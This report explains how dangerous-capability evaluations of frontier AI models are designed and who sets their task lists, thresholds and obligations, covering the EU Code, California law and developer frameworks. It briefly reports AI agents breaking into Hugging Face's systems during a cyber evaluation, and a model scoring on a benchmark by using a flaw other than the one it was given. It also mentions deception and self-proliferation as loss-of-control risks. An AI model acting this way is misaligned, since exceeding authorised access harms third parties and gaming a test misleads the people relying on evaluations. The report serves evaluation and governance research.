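# Who sets the task lists for dangerous-capability evaluations of frontier AI models, and whether developers treat them as binding

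## What a task list is and what it would mean for one to bind

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model can do things that would help cause severe harm, regardless of how it behaves in ordinary use. Developers run these tests on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, usually before release. A test might measure whether a model can help a beginner troubleshoot a failed virology experiment, or whether it can break into well-defended software without human guidance. The results influence what protections the developer gives the model, who may use it, and occasionally whether the developer releases it.

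In an early paper on the subject, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several research institutes distinguished dangerous-capability evaluations from alignment evaluations, which test whether a model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures the abilities themselves, since a model that refuses every request for help with a cyberattack may still be able to carry one out.

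Nobody can test a general-purpose model for everything it might do, so someone has to choose what to test. Shevlane and colleagues described their own list of dangerous capabilities as non-exhaustive, and they left out generally useful skills such as browsing the internet even though an attacker would want them. The choice depends on a threat model, which states who would cause the harm, by which steps, and where a model could help. For example, OpenAI tests whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory protocols when the concern is a novice making a known pathogen, and whether it can predict how a change to a protein alters the protein's function when the concern is an expert designing a new one. Developers who start from different threat models get results that are hard to compare. *FUSE* (2026), a proposal for a common evaluation framework, criticizes existing tests because most are specific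 to one vendor or one capability and nobody can combine them into a single profile.

### The four levels of a list

A task list is the set of risk domains, capabilities and test tasks that a body says a model should be evaluated on, with pass marks if the body gives them. OpenAI's treatment of cyber risk in GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, includes all four of these levels of detail.

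A risk domain is a broad class of harm, in this case cyber offence. Cyber offence is one of three domains that OpenAI tracks under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for, what thresholds it sets, and what it does when a model reaches one.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states a capability threshold within the domain, which is the level of capability at which a developer or an authority calls for extra safeguards or a halt. (A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the report a developer publishes with a model, including its evaluation results.) A model reaches the "Critical" level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention. It also reaches that level if it can devise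 and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

That definition can't be tested directly, so test tasks have to replace "many", "hardened" and "critical" with particular pieces of software. OpenAI adopted four public benchmarks. One of them, ExploitBench, gives the model 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and scores it on how far it gets towards running code of its own choosing. This is a proxy task, a safe and measurable task that stands in for the dangerous one, and OpenAI notes that the set-up falls short of a full production browser. OpenAI added its own tests, and its security staff supervised long attempts on a real browser and a real operating system in a laboratory. It also worked with Irregular, a security company that acted as an external evaluator, meaning a person or body outside the developer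 that tests the model.

The last level is the pass mark, the score that counts as a warning. OpenAI's account of the cyber tests doesn't give one. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated because in one task the model failed with the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it then built a newer set of 20 flaws, and that it reached its verdict of Critical by weighing the benchmarks together with the experts' findings.

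In biology, OpenAI does give numbers. Its "indicative threshold" for a set of 322 virology questions is 31%, roughly what a virologist at the 80th percentile scored, and Astra got 55.78%. For a newer test of protein prediction, OpenAI chose the threshold after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it acknowledges that the choice was difficult. In 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, set itself a stricter aim. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a longer-term ambition to attach a set of evaluations to each capability threshold and define in advance which results would count as exceeding it.

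A pass mark fixed in advance leaves a developer less room to explain away a bad result, but relying on judgement is not always more lenient. OpenAI called Astra Critical in cyber without a stated numerical threshold, and it applied its High safeguards in biology even though Astra fell short on one of the four relevant tests.

A score also depends on elicitation, the effort an evaluator makes to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools or further training. In the browser test, OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. The model took 29 hours to break a build that turned out to lack some protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. An evaluator who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. OpenAI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on what the model can do. A list that names a task without specifying the elicitation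 effort leaves much of the test to the evaluator's discretion.

### Who sets the list

Several kinds of body set lists, and they tend to work at different levels:

- Developers write domains and thresholds into their safety frameworks and choose most of the tests.
- Outside researchers publish candidate lists and build benchmarks, while industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, write up common practice.
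- Government institutes design and run tests of their own, such as the UK institute's suite of 95 narrow cyber tasks, which Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes.
- Legislators and regulators create legal duties and sometimes name the domains those duties cover.

So more than one party can set the task list for a single model. For Astra, the European Union named cyber offence as a domain, OpenAI wrote the capability threshold, the makers of public benchmarks supplied many of the tasks, and Irregular added its own.

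The division matters because the tasks can change the finding. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's main suite, but none of the seven in the hardest class. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of the 226. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that offensive use of the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but that the capabilities observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's staff reported working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The targets and conditions differed, so the two results may well be compatible. Still, someone with only the results from Irregular's tasks would have had a weaker case for calling Astra Critical under a definition that depends on the word "hardened".

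### Two senses of "binding"

A task list can be called binding because a developer is obliged to follow it or because the developer follows it in practice, and discussions easily shift between the two meanings.

The strongest formal obligation would be a legal duty to test for items on a list that somebody else wrote, and the European Union comes nearest to imposing one. Its AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, and they can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Signatories must give particular attention to four categories of risk and look for other systemic risks as well, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). A provider may instead prove compliance by other appropriate means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025),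 which also dates the start of the European Commission's enforcement powers to 2 August 2026.

A weaker grade is a legal duty to follow a list that the developer wrote for itself, which is roughly how California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act works. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with that law, and the document is also its public summary under the EU Code. A public promise with no statute behind it, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is weaker still. OpenAI can rewrite this promise, and it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would. Academic benchmarks carry no obligation at all, so a developer can ignore one without breaking a law or a promise.

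The same sentence can fall under two of these grades, depending on which document it appears in. The top cyber tier in the *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical almost word for word. That definition is a promise in the Preparedness Framework, but in the *Frontier Governance Framework* it is part of OpenAI's documentation under California law.

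A task list's practical force depends on whether the developer runs the tasks, publishes the results, and lets them affect its decisions. OpenAI clearly ran its cyber tasks on Astra and reported the results, and there is good evidence that it also acted on them. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could no longer rule out the Critical level. OpenAI then extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, and at launch it restricted advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. Similarly, in November it rated a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical and released it only to vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

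The act test is the hardest of the three to apply because it requires showing that the task list caused the developer's action, and outsiders mostly see only the order of events. OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks that summer. It said it slowed down because of the early Astra results and a July incident in which its agents, while taking a cyber evaluation, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The pause would probably have happened without any threshold in the Preparedness Framework.

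A risk's official status can differ from its practical effect on a developer, as with harmful manipulation. It is one of the EU Code's four categories, so it has more official backing than anything OpenAI merely promises. Yet in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and sets no tiers for it. The company argues that many of these risks, including influence operations, are better handled by monitoring after release than by evaluating the model beforehand. This argument has some merit, because the effect of a propaganda campaign depends on audiences and accounts that laboratory tests don't include. OpenAI may still test for manipulation, but it states no level at which a result would trigger anything. By contrast, OpenAI's own Critical cyber threshold helped determine who could use Astra.

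### Where the recurring domains came from

Most current lists contain some version of the same four domains: chemical and biological weapons (often widened to include radiological and nuclear weapons, and abbreviated CBRN), cyber offence, loss of control, and manipulation. These lists took shape in 2023 and 2024.

In May 2023 Shevlane and colleagues published a table of nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is being tested, and self-proliferation is its ability to escape its environment and keep itself running. They focused on harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They excluded harms that come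 from a model performing its task badly, and those that arise mainly from how AI interacts with wider social and economic forces, because they thought testing a model reveals less about such harms.

The methods were crude at that stage. In July 2023 *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a set of proposals for governing frontier models, described the usual procedure as naming an undesirable behaviour and then improvising ways to test whether a model would produce it. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework late that year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. In 2024 a team led by Mary Phuong, one of Shevlane's co-authors, tested Google's Gemini models. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents, lists that team's domains as persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation, self-reasoning and CBRN.

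Governments were arriving at similar priorities. In 2024 the AI Security Institute gave priority to chemical and biological misuse, cyber offence, autonomous systems and effects on society, including the manipulation of people's beliefs. It chose these areas mainly for their potential for harm, but it also preferred areas where government had special expertise, above all in national security, and where it would not duplicate other work. At the AI summit in Seoul that year, 27 countries and the EU recognised that governments had a role in setting thresholds.

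Later lists appear to group the nine capabilities of 2023 into categories. Weapons acquisition narrowed to CBRN, and cyber-offence remained a category. Deception, situational awareness and self-proliferation became part of loss of control, which OpenAI now grades by a model's autonomy, its ability to deceive and its potential for unauthorised action. The threshold for severity has also dropped far below the one Shevlane and colleagues used. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

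The Singapore Consensus of July 2026, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, is a current statement from outside the companies. It sets out research priorities for each of cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, and loss of control, alongside newer concerns such as child safety and mental health. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) present it as a scientific consensus and explicitly not as a policy document, so it doesn't oblige anyone to test anything.

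Manipulation has been the least consistently included of the four. It is not among the three categories that OpenAI tracks under the Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) also omits it from its account of usual practice, which lists CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and autonomous AI research as standard subjects, and deception and the undermining of control as additional subjects that some developers assess.

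## How a threat is turned into a list of test tasks

After evaluators agree on a domain, such as cyber offence or biological weapons, they still have to decide almost everything about the test. They describe an attacker and a route to harm, identify the steps where the attacker would struggle, and ask which model capability would remove the obstacle. They then choose a safe task to stand in for that capability, measure how well people do on it, and decide what score should cause alarm. Threat specialists make the first judgements, followed by test designers and then whoever sets the threshold. Early mistakes are the hardest to spot because they can leave a dangerous capability without a test that would reveal it.

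### From an attacker to an obstacle

A usable threat model can be as short as a paragraph. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a cybercrime group attacks a large American company. The group sends targeted phishing emails to get in, installs malware, moves through the network until it has administrator rights, and then steals data or money or demands a ransom. Cybersecurity experts vetted the scenario, and the researchers divided it into six components. Two are counts (how many groups would try this, and how often in a year), three are probabilities of getting through a stage, and the last is the damage from a successful attack.

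Splitting the attack into stages makes it easier to see where a model's help would matter. If most groups get stuck while moving through the network, a model that is good at this adds more danger than one that improves phishing emails that already work. But evaluators can easily choose a stage for convenience instead. Murray and colleagues concentrated on the malware stage because writing malware resembles ordinary coding, for which several benchmarks already existed. That was reasonable in a pilot study, but it reverses the derivation, because the researchers chose the obstacle to fit the available tests. A whole task list built this way would cover whatever is easy to measure.

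In biology, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, starts with a person who has some background in the life sciences but no experience with the specialised software that scientists use to predict and design biological molecules. A model would make up for this inexperience by choosing the right program and running it for them. The researchers selected programs using their own expertise and an earlier index that ranks such programs by risk. They left out programs that only display or annotate existing data because they judged that these don't ease the hardest parts of weapons development.

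Lee and colleagues note that the software's designs often still need extensive filtering and laboratory testing, so someone who manages to use the software with a model's help may still be unable to do the laboratory work. A capability changes the risk only if it weakens an obstacle that was holding somebody back. The security non-profit NTI therefore holds, in its *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, that no evaluation directly measures biological risk.

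### What a low score has to rest on

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic AI risk, found that evaluations using proxy tasks rely on an unstated inference. If evaluators try and fail to get a model to do the proxy tasks, they infer that the model probably lacks the dangerous capability and is safe to deploy. Barnett and Thiergart identified three main assumptions behind this inference.

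The threat models must cover every route to harm that an attacker would find. Barnett and Thiergart believe this may be achievable for human misuse with enough expert help, though it is hard when the attacker is a state. They are more doubtful about AI systems acting on their own, which might find routes that people would miss.

The proxy tasks also have to be valid. A low score is reassuring only if a model must be able to do the proxy task to do the dangerous one. Otherwise, a model can fail the test and still help an attacker. A high score demonstrates danger only if a model that can do the proxy task can also do most of the real one. Easy tasks are therefore better for showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability, while demanding, realistic tasks are better for showing that it has one.

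Few benchmarks fully meet either condition. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that developers can train a model towards any task precise enough to benchmark, which inflates scores. A capable model can also fail for incidental reasons, such as a rate limit or a website's check that visitors are human.

Finally, elicitation has to be adequate. A companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), describes a benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of software flaws of a common type. When other researchers gave the same model different tools and a different way of working, it exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt and 100% when it could make several. A low score alone therefore doesn't show whether the model is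 weak or was tested poorly. For this reason, NTI accepts a low score as evidence against a capability only if the test was sensitive to that capability and the evaluators elicited the system adequately.

Evaluators who want a warning about the next model test for a precursor, a lesser capability that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. This works only if the precursor comes first and the gap is long enough for a round of testing. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody has a method for predicting how long the gap will be, or whether there will be one.

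They propose that regulators require developers to publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts, and that development stop if the justification is inadequate. They also say that many of the assumptions can't be well justified at present, so applying the rule literally would halt much of frontier development. A reader who rejects the proposal can still use the three assumptions to find weak points in a developer's claim that a model is safe.

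### One step or thirty-two

The verdict of an evaluation can depend on whether a task covers one step of an attack or all of them. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, all of which must succeed, and success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the next. A model that completes each step with probability *p* then completes the whole attack with probability *p*³². The table shows the result for three values of *p*, and also when analysts divide the same attack into nine larger stages.

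| Reliability at each step | Chance of completing 32 steps | Chance of completing 9 stages |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 39% |
| 95% | 19% | 63% |
| 99% | 72% | 91% |

A test of 100 separate steps may not distinguish a model that is 95% reliable on each step from one that is 99% reliable, because they would score about 95 and 99, and luck could account for a gap of that size. On the whole attack, the weaker model would succeed about one time in five and the stronger one nearly three times in four. A pass mark of 90% on single steps would therefore flag both models, while a pass mark of 50% on the whole attack would flag only the stronger one.

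The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a test called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to reach a protected database and extract the data, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Simulations of this kind often rely on the judgement of people who carry out attacks professionally. The security company SpecterOps, for example, says on its marketing page *Cyber Ranges for AI* that it models its scenarios on attacks its staff have carried out in clients' systems.

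Models went from failing this test to passing it fairly often within a few months in 2026. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete run, by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which finished 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. By August the best results were 6 and 7 out of 10, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 finished 1 of 10.

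In the simple formula, 3 successes in 10 correspond to about 96.3% reliability per step, and 7 in 10 to about 98.9%. This improvement of less than three percentage points per step more than doubles the number of completed attacks.

The formula is crude, however, partly because steps differ in difficulty. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, whose parameters anyone can download, kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. If every step were equally hard, failures would be scattered along the chain. A stall suggests that one step is especially hard or that the model can't sustain a long plan, and AISI says it can't tell which from the record of steps alone.

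A model can also try again after a failure. If a model succeeds at each step in 78% of attempts, it would complete the chain less than once in 2,000 runs with a single attempt per step. With two attempts per step it would finish about 20% of runs, and with three about 71%. Retries use tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per run, and it found that Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit.

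The steps are also not independent. A model that misunderstands the network at the start will probably fail at several later steps, and one that understands it will probably get through them. In the extreme case, all the failures happen in the same 5% of runs, so 95% reliability per step gives 95% overall, rather than the 19% expected if the steps were independent.

Even the number of steps depends on the analyst. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the same 32 steps into nine milestones and scores progress by milestone. If the 95% reliability applies to each milestone, the same attack has a 63% chance of success, as the table shows.

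Testing separate steps and testing a whole chain of them gave different results for GLM-5.2. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, which test separate skills, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On The Last Ones, a simulated network that tests a chain of steps, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. Closed models therefore lead downloadable ones by four months or nearly seven, depending on the test. AISI puts less weight on the longer figure because it has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks.

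Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark of complete attack scenarios, starts from the similar observation that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to combine them in sequence or recover from their own errors. Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate operational risk, although these failures would seem to make such tests overstate what a model can do.

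Even a test of the whole attack chain is only a proxy for a real attack. The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a path to the goal. UK AISI and CAISI therefore conclude from Kimi K3's one success only that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks if somebody directs it and gets it inside. The result can't show how the model would fare against a well-defended company.

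### Plain questions and scenarios

The framing of a task can matter as much as how much of the attack it covers. Lee and colleagues wrote 61 questions about choosing biological software. In 32, they named a function, such as generating protein structures, and asked which program would be most useful for it. In the other 29, they described a specific design goal with some potential for harm, so the model had to work out what kind of program the goal required. Seven leading models with access to web search answered every question twice, once by choosing from a list of 53 programs and once without a list.

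Many of the seven models scored at or near 80% on the plain questions, and all seven did worse on the scenarios. If the pass mark had been set between a model's two scores, an evaluator would have flagged the model using the plain questions but cleared it using the scenarios.

Part of the drop occurred because several of the closed models often refused the scenario questions, or a filter blocked them. A refusal is evidence about a model's safeguards rather than its capability. An attacker may find a way around those safeguards, and Lee and colleagues regard this particular protection as brittle. However, the models also did worse on the scenario questions they did answer.

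Another weakness of the comparison is that the scenarios may just have been harder, as the researchers acknowledge, because they wrote them separately instead of adding context to the plain questions. The study gives good evidence that two sensible sets of questions about one capability can produce different scores, but weaker evidence that models struggle with context itself.

Lee and colleagues also asked the models to run two of the programs without human help. In one exercise, an attempt counted as a success only if the final figure was within 0.01 of the correct one. Many of the failures came from a single mistake in a long process, and the researchers think a careful user who checked the model's work would probably have prevented some of them, although they haven't tested this. Requiring full autonomy makes sense if the threat is a model acting alone, but it probably understates the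 help a model would give a person working with it.

### Testing people instead of models

Evaluators can also test whether a model helps beginners by having beginners use it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. The participants had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled the work of making a virus, with a harmless laboratory virus in place of a dangerous one. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

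The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain.

Other measures from the same trial were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. When the researchers broke the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. They also pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from a modest reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling.

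The trial is hard to interpret mainly because so few people finished the core tasks. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, and subject experts and experienced forecasters in a companion survey predicted 12% and 27% for the same groups. With so few completions, the researchers calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Completing the whole sequence is closer to the feared harm than completing any single task, but when almost nobody does it, the trial can't show whether the groups differ. The result counts against the idea that mid-2025 models turned beginners into competent laboratory workers, but it can't rule out a smaller benefit or settle what later models would do.

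The result is still surprising, because by then models were outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Hong and colleagues offer two explanations. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The participants may also not have used the models well, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that some of what beginners lacked was easier to learn by watching.

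The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The researchers say funders had no authority over the design.

### Choosing the human baseline

A score means little without some idea of what people can do, and the trial shows that experts can misjudge this badly. The core sequence was even harder than they expected. They also expected growing cells to be difficult for people without a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it.

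Cyber evaluators face the same uncertainty on a larger scale, because they often rate a task by how long it would take a person. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its narrow cyber tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It has only a few human timings for the six longest tasks, which matter most for measuring the strongest models. AISI acknowledges that the estimates could be too high or too low.

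Someone also has to decide which people to compare the model with. Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, rates each challenge by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. OpenAI based its virology threshold on the scores of trained virologists. The trial compared beginners who had a model with beginners who didn't. These baselines suit different threats. A model that outperforms virologists on written questions might help a trained scientist, but the trial gives reason to doubt that it would help a beginner as much.

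### How experts set the pass mark

A benchmark does not determine the score at which a model becomes dangerous, so evaluators often ask experts. One established method is Delphi, in which an organiser puts the same questions to each expert separately, collects their answers and reasons, and circulates a summary without names. The experts then revise their answers, and the organiser may repeat the round several times. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous or forceful participant to sway the others. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces the method's principles to work by Dalkey and Helmer in 1963 and describes later versions as standard in high-stakes fields.

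To set a pass mark, an organiser would show the experts the test and ask what score would mean that a model gives real help to the attacker in the threat model. The experts may also give two scores, one above which evaluators treat the capability as present and a lower one below which they treat it as absent. In their proposed reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state any such scores. OpenAI's survey of outside experts on protein prediction was a simpler exercise than setting a pass mark in this way.

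For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a broader Delphi study, 272 experts from 37 countries estimated how severe the harm from various AI risks could be over five years. These estimates could help someone decide which domains belong on a task list, but they don't translate into a score on any particular test.

Murray and colleagues came closer to a pass mark, with a much smaller panel. They used a modified form of Delphi called IDEA, short for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. It includes open discussion and doesn't aim for consensus, so the organisers combine the final answers mathematically. The panel considered five Cybench challenges, which the fastest human teams had solved in 7 minutes to 5½ hours. For each one, the experts estimated the chance that the cybercrime group would succeed in creating its malware with help from a model that could solve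 that challenge but nothing harder. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance without AI at 25%.

In each round, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read the material and make a first estimate, five minutes to read and discuss one another's answers, and two and a half minutes to revise. For models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, they put the chance of success at 30–35%. For a model able to solve the hardest challenges, their estimates ranged from 40% to 65%.

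The method improves on a bare threshold because it attaches a consequence to each level of performance and lets others argue about where to set the limit. But the numbers are fragile. Of twenty people invited, eleven accepted and seven answered every question. The researchers discarded two experts' answers because they had misread what they were estimating, and the remaining experts disagreed widely. The estimates also cover only one stage of the attack and assume that the group has already broken in and can use the model's full capabilities.

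A larger project has since applied the approach to every quantity in a risk model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses both a panel of human experts and a simulated panel of language models. Simulated panels could make it practical to revise estimates whenever a new model appears, but part of the judgement would then come from the same kind of system that is being tested.

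Murray and colleagues' experts thought that the models of the time raised the criminals' chance of success by five to ten percentage points. Even a large and careful panel of malware experts couldn't settle whether an increase of that size should hold back a release, because that depends on how much additional crime people would accept in return for the model's benefits.

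## Lists that developers write for themselves

For most frontier models, the company that built the model decides how much added risk is acceptable. It writes the thresholds, judges whether a result crosses them and, according to the Frontier Model Forum, chooses a testing method to suit each model.

The method that requires the fewest resources compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer already considers safe. If the comparison is inconclusive, the developer can run more resource-intensive tests of single obstacles, and then simulated attacks. A developer can therefore keep a threshold unchanged for years while replacing every test used to assess whether a model has reached it.

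Anthropic at first had a stricter arrangement, specifying evaluations in advance, but dropped them in October 2024. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company explains that fixed tests could miss new risks or raise alarms too early, and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. After that, Anthropic had to argue that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. Its reasons for the change are sound, because models soon outgrow a fixed test, but outsiders lost a set of tasks they could use to check the company's verdict.

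### Three frameworks compared

The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026, with version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Google DeepMind's wording comes from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
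|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment |
| Who gets help, in the first biology threshold | People with basic technical training | Novices with basic relevant training | Actors with low to medium resources |
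| What the help must achieve | They make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | They create known biological or chemical threats | Expected harm rises at a severe scale |
| Baseline for the help | None stated | Tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |

The lists differ most on cyber offence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both set thresholds for it, but none of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy covers it. A model as good as GPT-6 Astra at breaking into software would reach OpenAI's highest level, but Anthropic has no corresponding threshold. METR listed cyber operations among the threats covered by the version of Anthropic's policy in force in 2025. Anthropic can still assess cyber risk in the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months, because its policy treats the listed threats as a minimum.

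The three developers' biology thresholds are similar, but the same test result could cross one threshold and not another. A model that helps a novice make, but not release, a known pathogen would meet OpenAI's wording but might not meet Anthropic's. All three thresholds also depend on judgement, because Anthropic's model must "significantly" help, OpenAI's must give "meaningful" assistance, and Google DeepMind's must add harm at a "severe" scale.

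The baseline matters because chatbots already give a lot of scientific help. If a company compared its new model with its competitors' current ones, the added risk would nearly always look small. OpenAI and Google DeepMind avoid this by comparing against a time or a world without such models. Anthropic does so for novel weapons, and gives the best models of 2023 as an example baseline.

### Who decides and who can amend

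At Anthropic, the chief executive and a staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and how the company will respond. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. Both must approve the decision beforehand only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

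The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also propose changes to the policy, including to the thresholds they apply. The board approves the changes after consulting the trust. The trust is the main check on the two officers, because it can appoint four of the seven directors. But all seven co-founders, together with a majority of voting shareholders, can dissolve it, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could use this power to neutralise the trust in a dispute over delaying a model. This risk has grown since Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, because a delay can now move the share price.

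OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviews and approves the threat model for each domain. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the group may review decisions about particular models, and that a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which helps staff this process. OpenAI denies the report.

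Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each write and revise their own frameworks. They can change a threshold without outside approval, although state laws now require some developers to follow whatever framework they publish.

### What companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish frameworks of this kind. Each company would set its own thresholds. Four more companies joined later. METR, which made the comparison, had introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023 and wanted companies to adopt them.

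METR examined the twelve policies that companies had published by December 2025. The table shows how many contain each element.

| Element | Policies out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Limits on how people can use a dangerous model | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
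| Testing that draws out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

More of the policies explain how the company may change the policy than define a capability that would trigger action. These counts record only whether a policy includes an element, not how firmly the company commits to it. For example, xAI's thresholds are unusually quantitative, but the company says it "may utilize" them.

The policies are more alike in the domains they cover. Eleven of the twelve include biological or chemical weapons, and METR finds that cyber offence and automated AI research are the other common subjects. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA include manipulation. Cohere, whose customers are mainly businesses, wrote a list that has little in common with the others, covering malware, child sexual exploitation, unlawful discrimination and insecure code. It was free to do so because the companies had agreed in Seoul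 to write a list but not on what it should contain.

### How OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI (2023) included persuasion in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, with a Critical level for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it presented the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. It limited the framework to dangers that met a specific definition of severe harm and said persuasion didn't meet it.

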